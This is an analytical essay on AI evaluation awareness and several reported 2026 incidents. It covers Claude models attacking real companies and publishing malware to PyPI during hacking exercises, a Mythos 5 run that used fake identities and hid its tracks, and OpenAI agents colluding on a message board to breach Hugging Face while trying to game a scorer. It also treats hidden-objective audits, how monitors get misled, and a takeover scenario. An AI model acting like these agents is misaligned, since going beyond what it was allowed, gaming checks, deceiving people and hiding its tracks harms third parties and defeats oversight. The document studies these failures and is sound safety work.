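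*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, say that leading models can often recognise tests, and offer a standard way to measure how well each model does this and how easy each test is to recognise. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models with a *probe*, a simple program that learns to read information from a model's internal activity. In all six, given one test prompt and one prompt from ordinary use, the probe would rate the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

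The same study cites evidence that evaluation awareness increases with model size, so the problem will probably grow. An outside evaluator has already declined to give a verdict on one leading model because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested.

Summerfield and colleagues think the term is too strong. In one well-known experiment, models read records of conversations and judged which came from tests. That is different from recognising that one is being tested, just as a program can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones without detecting whether its own computer is indoors. The criticism is fair for that experiment and for the probes, but it applies less to a model that writes mid-task that the situation looks staged.

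A model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a gap of more than 1% in how readily they complied with requests in the different settings, and another in which stating that it was in a test had little effect on a model's behaviour. Lynch and colleagues examined 20 runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 12 of them it wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly interfered in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so it behaved no better when it raised the possibility of a test. The difference between 55.1% and 6.5% for Claude Opus 4 is therefore not typical of all models, but evaluators still can't ignore it, because they don't know in advance which models will behave the same way.

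### Better evidence than calm

Evaluators can learn more from ten different situations than from a thousand similar ones. Tests should include work with tools, long tasks, users who want bad advice and chances to cheat with little risk of discovery. The model shouldn't have practised on the same situations. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest adding cues from the training data, such as code templates or the wording of inoculation prompts. The developer is best placed to do this, since an outsider who had never seen the poisonous fish recipes in the training data would be unlikely to ask about a fishing trip.

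The stakes should also seem real to the model. Records of agents' everyday work are useful because nobody has staged them. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent that published a personal attack on a software project volunteer after he rejected its contribution, to make him change his mind. This is better evidence about behaviour outside tests than any invented office scenario. But everyday work rarely gives an agent the chance to gain a great deal of power, and nobody wants to learn about its disposition by waiting until it has that chance.

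Evaluators could instead try to make a model believe that a test is real. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model to treat any statement in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew. They trained it on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, then tested it with facts it had never seen. On simple questions, the share of answers that relied on the new fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. They also looked inside the model for signs of words such as "false" and "wrong" while it read a false fact, and found many in the original model but few in the trained one.

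This may become a useful method, but their first attempts to use it in alignment tests had negative results. The small models they studied often already acted as if ordinary invented scenarios were real, so there was little to improve. Jose and Stastny's experiment is another reason for caution. Their model also seemed to hold the belief they had given it, by every measure they tried, but the belief did not have the effect they expected on later training.

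Examining a model's internals may help because a model that has learned to behave well in tests may still carry traces of its aims. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the programs that rate models' answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's parameters and training data all discovered the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

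With only four teams, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from looking inside the model and how much from reading its training data. *AuditBench* (2026) made a larger comparison using 56 models that researchers had trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it when asked. An AI investigator used different sets of tools to try to identify each behaviour. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only prompted the model, especially when other models wrote a wide variety of prompts. The behaviours were harder to find in models that had learned them from demonstrations, and harder still after stronger training against confessing.

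Because researchers had deliberately given these models their hidden behaviours, they could check the investigator's findings. An evaluator who finds no hidden behaviours in a company's new model can't check whether she missed any. But she can test her methods beforehand on models with known hidden behaviours and measure how many her methods miss. If they miss 20%, and any hidden behaviours in the new model are no harder to find, a clean result is about as informative as one from the harder test in the example.

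## Hacking exercises that reached real companies

In 2026, evaluators accidentally saw how models behave when a hacking exercise reaches real systems. AI companies measure hacking skill with *capture-the-flag exercises*, in which the player must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text called the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models attempting these exercises entered the systems of three real organisations.

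Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. Both Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the exercises, believed this, but a misunderstanding between them had left the connection open. The models had their usual safety training but not the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products.

Anthropic looked for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's system, or about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't measure how often a model will attack a real company it can reach when its exercise has gone wrong, because most of the runs may never have put a model in that position. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a seventh run, which the first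 search had missed. A much wider search, of about 481 million records of work by Anthropic's models, found nothing else as serious.

### When the targets began to look real

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of someone who used an invented company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without success, it came across a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead. Four runs reached the same company. In all four, the model recognised that the system was real, but this never made it stop. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' records and deleted an account.

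Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish harmful software under a name that the invented company's staff were expected to install. It needed an account on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. While trying to register, it noticed signs that the site was genuine, and wrote that publishing there would then be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the setting was staged, because it didn't recognise the genuine certificates that confirmed the sites' identity and took the computers' 2026 date as proof of staging. A model's training text ends some time before people use the model, so the true date can look like an invented future date.

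Mythos 5 never seriously reconsidered. When security companies' scanners installed its software, the model took the scanners for scripted characters. PyPI removed the software within the hour, but fifteen real systems had already run it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target machine when the exercise automatically shut it down after 24 hours. The model went looking for the target, reached the internet and spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet and that the neighbouring machines belonged to other competitors' exercises, and it broke into one of those machines. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of bounds and stopped.

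Anthropic wrote in July that this was the behaviour it most wanted to see, and that only the newest of the three models had shown it. It thought the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

The warning was justified, because the model rarely stopped when Anthropic later replayed its run. Each replay started from the point where the research model had originally stopped and allowed up to ten more actions, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of them. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and 94% within 500. But if the same mistaken belief kept it going each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, never stopped in replays from the same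 point.

The run that Anthropic's first search had missed involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to give up, but the command for ending the exercise didn't work. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's system, which it took for part of the exercise, and read someone's personal information. When Anthropic changed the research model's instructions to let it abandon a broken task without penalty, it also gave up, in every replay that started from the point where its target went down.

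A system that tries eight times to quit does not appear to have large aims. These two models did harm partly because they had an impossible task and no working way to end it, though they could still have refused to attack anyone.

### An accident or a bad disposition?

In July, Anthropic judged that no model had pursued a goal of its own. The models had done what the exercise asked while mistaken about where they were, and the company called this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This view has considerable merit. If an army gives soldiers live ammunition for a training exercise and tells them it is blank, we blame whoever supplied it. But we would also blame a soldier who saw holes appearing in the wall and kept firing because he had been told the rounds were blank.

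Mythos 5 saw many signs that the exercise was not closed off from the outside world. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, and most email providers required a phone number. To pay for a phone number, it tried credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. Hardly any capture-the-flag exercise would require this. Even in July, Anthropic acknowledged that going this far was not ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

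Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, identified two faults in the models besides the faults in the set-up. One is biased reasoning, which means interpreting the evidence in whatever way lets the task continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep trying even when this could do harm. The September assessment examined both at length. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

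To test for bias, its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that the original had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the original had clearly done so for about 1%. The gap was smaller for the research model while it was testing the internet, with 66% for the copies and 31% for the original. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers asked the copies a direct question, while the original had a job to do and had been told it was in a simulation. But it shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet.

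The researchers also asked Mythos 5, at many points in the record of the run, whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the software, it almost never did, even though the evidence that the systems were real had grown. So it moved away from the right answer as it became more committed to its plan, rather than just failing to correct a false belief it had started with.

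The strongest evidence against the July reading comes from replays that began just before the model committed to the plan. When evidence that the site was real was added, the share of replays in which the model mentioned that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, the same as without the evidence. If a mistaken belief fully explained its behaviour, the model should have gone ahead less often once that belief weakened. Only an explicit statement that the site was live on the public internet kept it from uploading the software there, and even then it looked for a simulated site to use instead in 22% of the replays.

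Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic found weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. The company considers this evidence inconclusive, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

I don't think we need to settle that question to judge the behaviour. In one replay, a researcher asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When he asked why it was going ahead, it called the figure a lazy hedge, lowered it to 1 or 2% and carried on. This was reckless even if Mythos 5 was completely sincere, just as it would be reckless to fire a gun at a friend in a game if there were a one-in-twenty chance that it was loaded.

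Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When asked during the attack whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to be there, usually guessing that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. Proof that the business was years old barely changed its behaviour. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of replays in which it touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and in most of those it only read pages. An explicit note from the operator reduced the share to zero.

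Ruthlessness in a board game is harmless because nothing on the board is real and everyone at the table has agreed to play. In the hacking exercises, Mythos 5 talked itself into believing that nothing was real, and Opus 4.7 assumed that everyone involved had agreed. Opus 4.7 had not considered who gave it permission, and when researchers asked, it conceded every time that nobody had.

### Persistence without a larger aim

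Mythos 5 wanted the flag in Soares's behaviourist sense, because it kept returning to its target through nearly 1,900 actions and repeated obstacles. Christiano replied that people can change what a model wants by changing its instructions, and Anthropic's replays partly support this. When a reminder to leave outside systems alone was the last thing Mythos 5 had read, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. When it had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. The operator could change what the model wanted, but the change soon began to wear off as the model kept working.

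The search for money also looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale. Ambition, as defined at the start, includes gathering resources for a goal, and Mythos 5 looked for money, a phone number and other people's passwords to retrieve a hidden piece of text. But it stopped looking for a phone number once it found an email provider that didn't require one. An agent that valued resources for their own sake, or was saving them for later use, would have had less reason to stop. Anthropic found no sign in any of its incidents that a model had pursued an aim beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or hidden what it had done.

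It found no single cause in training either, but it found one plausible source of the belief in a simulation. Many training tasks take place on imitation websites, so models may learn to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. During training, Mythos 5 once paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was only in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. It was right, and no one lost any money, but the habit of treating "this is probably fake" as permission is still a problem. Cases like this made up only about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training, and they became rarer as training went on.

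Anthropic also trained one version of Mythos 5 on some tasks that were impossible by design, where the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. It released another version, trained without these tasks, because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now regrets that choice. Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted this kind of commercial pressure against mild agents. Anthropic has since reversed course by adding more such training to a half-trained Mythos 5, which gave it an average score of about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

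### The UK institute's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident at the end of July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. This time the evaluators had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 runs combined.

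In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

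AISI thinks the agent did all this to finish its exercise, and that deception emerged as a by-product. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", or granting a wish in a way the wisher never intended. The agent still had no larger aim, but it did hide its tracks and leave public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, so the narrowness that Anthropic found in its own incidents doesn't extend to this one. Later agents found and used what it had left behind, so the nine runs were not independent decisions and don't show that Mythos 5 does this about 21% of the time.

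The evaluators' mistakes explain some of what happened. In several runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to think that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. In others, the agent had everything it needed and behaved the same way. OpenAI says the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't explain how they could use the open internet. Unlike Anthropic's agents, these hadn't been told that they had no internet connection, so they had less reason to think the internet was fake.

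In August, AISI was unsure how far Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI and Anthropic published further analyses on 23 October. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports AISI's finding that the model continued even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. It often did so after acknowledging that continuing could cause harm.

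This is worse than the PyPI case, in which telling the model the truth plainly kept it off the real site. Mistaken belief can explain some of Mythos 5's conduct but evidently not all of it. The situation didn't force the model to attack, either. In Anthropic's replays from one point in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) treats the incident as evidence about the model's alignment, whereas the emphasis in July was on operations.

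Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that made the model. Anthropic has given METR access to its records and staff, initially for eight weeks, for an independent investigation of Anthropic's four incidents. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, is separate and much more limited. It relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August, so it is not an outside check on what happened in the runs.

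### What conduct in a simulation predicts

According to Kumari, AISI noted that models other than Mythos 5 had also carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulated tests. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install.

OpenAI says its newer model GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. To check this in a simulation, we would need to know how often each model attempted an attack, not just how often it completed one, because completing an attack depends on skill as well as inclination. If an older and a newer model both attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and the older one succeeded in 20% of its attempts and the newer one in 90%, they would complete attacks in 6% and 27% of runs despite being equally inclined to attack.

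Anthropic also built simulations. In one, the model faces a capture-the-flag exercise that it can solve only by going outside the permitted systems. In another, it does ordinary programming work that it can't finish without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox.

| Model | Hacking exercises with a severely harmful action | Programming tasks with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
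| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its models in all of these simulations, but by Anthropic's own figures, Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave it, yet did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking exercises. The rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because another model adjusted each scenario to provoke bad behaviour. They still suggest that a single number can't describe how reckless a model is.

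In every hacking exercise where a model did severe harm, it had first expressed the belief that something was fake. In about three-quarters of Mythos 5's cases, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the computers were real but took the people for bots or actors. Its belief that something was fake was correct, because the researchers had made everything up. A model that attacks only what it correctly believes is fake has done nothing wrong, so these results alone can't show what it would do to a real company.

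The missing quantity is how often the model would mistake the real thing for a dummy. Call this chance *m*. Let *a* be the chance that it attacks when it thinks it is in a simulation, and *b* the chance that it attacks when it thinks the situation is real. Faced with a real target, its chance of attacking is

*m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *b*.

Suppose a model never knowingly attacks a real target, so *b* is 0, but attacks in 80% of the cases it believes are simulations, so *a* is 0.8. If it mistakes a real target for a simulated one 1% of the time, so *m* is 0.01, it will attack 0.8% of the real targets it meets in such tasks. Over 100,000 tasks, that would be 800 real attacks, even though the model only attacks what it believes is simulated. Researchers can use a simulation to help estimate *a*, but not *m*, because in a simulation the model is right to believe that the target isn't real.

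The calculation is more worrying if *m* depends on what the model is trying to do. Mythos 5 became more confident that its world was fake as it grew more committed to a plan that would be wrong in a real one. If an obstacle that only an attack can remove raises *m* from 1% to 50%, the same model will attack 40% of the time. Biased reasoning would then lead the model to act as ruthlessly in the real world as it does in a game, exactly when ruthlessness helps it reach its goal.

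A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, which is based on a language model, over the record of the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when Mythos 5's reasoning was removed, but only about 1% when it could read the reasoning, which led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse, so evaluators can't correct for it by assuming the effect always runs in one direction. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail much less often when it said it was being tested, whereas Mythos 5 used the belief that nothing was real as an excuse. A model may take an office scandal for a test of its ethics, and a hacking exercise for a game with no one else in it. The first kind of suspicion makes the model look better in the test than it would otherwise, while the second can make it look worse.

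Anthropic has added its simulations to the checks it runs before releasing a model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, notes that the report accompanying a later model has a section on publishing harmful content to public software registries. A good score on such tests will mean more if the model hasn't been trained on similar cases, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been before its blackmail test.

Anthropic also advises evaluators to replace "You do not have internet access" with "You should not access the internet". A model that is told it has no access, but finds a connection anyway, has a reason to think that whatever it reaches must be fake. An instruction not to access the internet still applies when the connection turns out to be live. But a model may not keep following that instruction, since these runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours and Mythos 5 had often stopped following a similar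 rule after three turns.

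## How agents trying to pass a test came to attack Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent received a piece of software with one known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. Within days, hundreds of agents were working hard to get around this rule, and in doing so they broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

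OpenAI let three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, study what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other began to communicate, and how about 700 of them joined the attack. The account is detailed enough for us to ask what the agents wanted at each step.

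### From an impossible task to a message board

ExploitGym estimates that about 30–40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. These impossible tasks were included unintentionally, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some with large enough budgets to run for days, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Thousands of agents were therefore probably working on tasks they could not complete honestly.

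One of them worked for hours before concluding that the flaw it was working on could never reveal the flag. By then it had noticed traces of other agents in Artifactory, a shared store from which agents could install software. It realised that it could leave messages there, and asked the other agents for ideas. At this point it was looking for help, as most people do when they are stuck on an exercise, although OpenAI had meant it to work alone.

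Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, which allowed any agent to calculate its own flag without using the specified flaw. They could have passed by submitting these flags, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had found its flag. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check the record of their work and disqualify them.

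The agents already had what they needed to pass, but they were still unsure, so they spent the following days trying to get past a check that didn't exist. They resembled Bostrom's machine that has made its 32 paperclips and keeps gathering resources to recount them.

The agents now wanted a way to convince the scorer that any flag was honestly won, even on an impossible task. Their goal was still only a test score, but a method that worked for one agent would work for all of them, so agents with different tasks had a reason to cooperate. A new agent with the same task as the board's founder, but a larger budget, became the main coordinator. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and other agents passed its work on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that began with it.

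Some agents tried to replace the software they had to attack with an easier version, and others looked for ways to interfere with the scoring. About 7% of the transcripts include small tests in which agents tampered with the records of their own actions.

### Why the agents went to Hugging Face

The board's founder had noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that contained another model's attempts at a similar test, and asked whether anyone had a way in. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose private files. Once another agent had confirmed this, hundreds left their other projects, and the share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%.

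That afternoon an agent began running its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents ran code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

OpenAI first thought, and said in July, that the models had aimed to gather test solutions from Hugging Face's database, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. To check the motives, Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

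| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or reach it directly | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent's assignment, or a division of labour | 25 |
| To reset the software they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

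The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. When the AI system picked one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The two reasons were often hard to separate, since records of other attempts might show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's first account therefore had some basis but was incomplete. Many agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something worth sharing.

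The third row is the most relevant to ambition. Two-thirds of these agents showed a general interest in gaining access that any of them might use later. This looks like instrumental convergence, on a far larger scale than Mythos 5's search for a phone number.

Even so, they mostly used their access for purposes tied to the test. The main coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the software it had to attack, and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. Its transcript ends soon afterwards, though, so it may just have run out of budget. When Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, one agent decided to wait until the service recovered, and another posted on the board that its credential had stopped working. Other agents had gone back to attacking OpenAI's software store, where they obtained administrator credentials.

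### Knowing that the attack was out of bounds

OpenAI's agents had less of an excuse than Mythos 5, which had thought its PyPI attack was part of a simulation. The investigators checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found that agents often acknowledged they were doing something unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." They found no agent that had decided hacking Hugging Face was part of its task.

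Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in, though some may have joined only briefly. One agent refused completely after it saw that another had probably uploaded malicious datasets. A second agent realised that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to because of the ethical risk, but it kept using its stolen credentials.

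A third agent found that it could send email from a system the agents had hacked. It considered politely asking the owner of a private dataset for access, but first asked the board for permission. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security, and the third agent obeyed.

These agents had some scruples, which sometimes changed what they did. Oddly, they were willing to break into a company's servers but objected to emailing one of its users. Perhaps the email was easy to give up because they had other ways to get data, whereas giving up the attack would have meant losing their best hope of learning about the scorer. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems can treat certain actions as ruled out, but a prohibition does little good if a system obeys it only when it is easy to follow.

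No agent told a human what was happening. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered it. One decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Others saw no obvious way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. A simple way to report problems might have led these others to speak up, but it wouldn't have helped with agents that thought reporting wasn't their task.

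### Agents that risked their own tasks

An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't use its own result to learn how the scorer worked. The board let it arrange for information to reach other agents after it had stopped, though doing so might spoil its own attempt and would gain it nothing. Other experiments could crash the agent that ran them. One volunteer tried to make its system restart and never reported back, and the others then warned everyone not to repeat the test.

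Coordinators looked for agents that had little budget left and sometimes pressured them. One agent promised to take part in an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that it had no chance of passing anyway and that the result could save hundreds, and the first agent appears to have agreed. A different agent had a very large budget left and didn't want to waste it, but others persuaded it. It reasoned that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero" and that the sacrifice was "rational."

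Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that giving up this chance to run an experiment would raise the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. On average, it would lose 0.02 passes and the others would gain two. An agent that cared only about its own score would not run the experiment, because it would get none of the benefit. An agent that runs it is pursuing a larger goal than the one it was given, and a goal of helping every agent to pass has no obvious end while new agents keep arriving.

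The agents didn't all behave like this. The one that first proposed sending back information about the scorer cancelled its own experiment minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its score too high and the benefit too small. But Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents using others' work without contributing, and many agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks.

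### Which model was more inclined to attack?

About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI used only internally and describes as highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators don't say how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, so we can't conclude that the internal model was 19 times as inclined to attack.

If there were 700 attackers, about 665 were copies of the internal model and 35 were copies of Sol. If OpenAI had launched 19,000 copies of the internal model and 1,000 of Sol, 3.5% of each would have attacked, and the two models would have been equally inclined to do so. If it had launched 10,000 of each, the rates would have been 6.65% and 0.35%, and the internal model would have attacked at 19 times Sol's rate.

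OpenAI's search for agents that had found the message board produced transcripts from 1,074 copies of the internal model and 122 copies of Sol. On these figures, roughly 62% of the internal model's copies and 29% of Sol's joined the attack. This is weak evidence of a real difference, though a much smaller one than 19 to 1. The difference might also come from the agents' budgets, tasks or starting times, since an agent that stopped before 11 July had little chance to join.

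### Whether training for persistence brings ambition

OpenAI says it trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things. A persistent agent keeps working at its task when things go wrong. Persistence is different from ambition, but on an impossible task it can lead to much the same behaviour.

Suppose an agent tries one approach after another, starting with the most ordinary, and the first harmful approach is the twentieth on its list. An agent with a 20% chance of giving up after each failure will reach the twentieth approach about 1.4% of the time. An agent with a 1% chance of giving up will reach it about 83% of the time. The two agents have the same aim and the same list, and neither prefers harmful methods, but the more persistent one is much more likely to run out of harmless ones.

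OpenAI concludes that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. "Amplify" seems the right word, because copies of Sol also joined the attack and OpenAI doesn't single out Sol as unusually persistent.

Training could also have taught the model to get around its restrictions, which is worse than refusing to give up. OpenAI traces the message boards back to May, when it was training models on other tasks. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't reach, and it tried to break out through Artifactory. Four days later another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May they had used what they learned from each other to reach the internet. OpenAI says it trained the internal model while this message board and internet access were available.

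The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI also found that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. If breaking out had sometimes earned a reward, the model may have learned to respond to a blocked task by breaking out and looking for other agents. Before either report appeared, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) suspected that training was the main cause, citing OpenAI's statement that the trouble began in a training run in May.

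The agents' behaviour in early July fits this explanation. After their heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating again by a new method. Deleting the messages had not removed whatever led the model to build a message board. But the agents may also have come up with the idea again because they were stuck on similar problems and could see signs of each other.

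In MacDiarmid's experiment, rewarding a model for cheating made it misbehave more widely. Nobody has shown that this happened with OpenAI's internal model. OpenAI trained that model to persist and to collaborate, in an environment it could get out of, and we can't tell from the attack alone how much each of these contributed.

Researchers could learn more by training similar models, each with only one of these features, and giving them both solvable and impossible tasks in a properly sealed system. If persistence training creates ambition, the persistent model should gather credentials even when it doesn't need them, or keep expanding its access after it has passed. If the training only prolongs the search, the model should stop once it succeeds. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that it had deactivated and encrypted the original model and restricted researchers' access to it, so outsiders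 can't easily test it. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, could replay their models' incidents and change one detail at a time.

Companies could also train agents to give up on impossible tasks, as Anthropic has done, if commercial pressure allows it.

### What the investigators could and couldn't establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. It let them quote only thirty excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase the rest. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They say that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

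The greatest difficulty was the amount of material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, so the investigators left most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

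These problems affect the claims about motives more than the count of agents involved. The count is fairly reliable, because the investigators traced nearly all of a random sample of 100 messages to agents in their transcripts. The claims about motives depend on Sol's reading and on the agents' written reasoning. The investigators found that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, which is reassuring, but an overly charitable reader would tend to find the same thing.

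### A step towards takeover, or a test taken too far?

After the investigation, Cotra said she personally found the incident far more alarming than she had expected. Six months earlier, a typical known case of cheating was a single agent altering a test so that it would pass. In July, over a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted individual agents. She said that, compared with the earlier cases, this felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

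She thinks another jump of this size could result in agents keeping a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that leading agents will probably be capable of this within six months. They could then bring newer models into the operation and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed more of its work to AI, they might gain control of the company itself, at a time when governments and armies also depended on its systems. She accepts that the agents in July weren't trying very hard to hide from people.

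Later events give her worry some support. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to Artifactory. They then gained control of some of OpenAI's cloud systems. So one group of agents can use access that another group gained, even if no agent planned a lasting operation.

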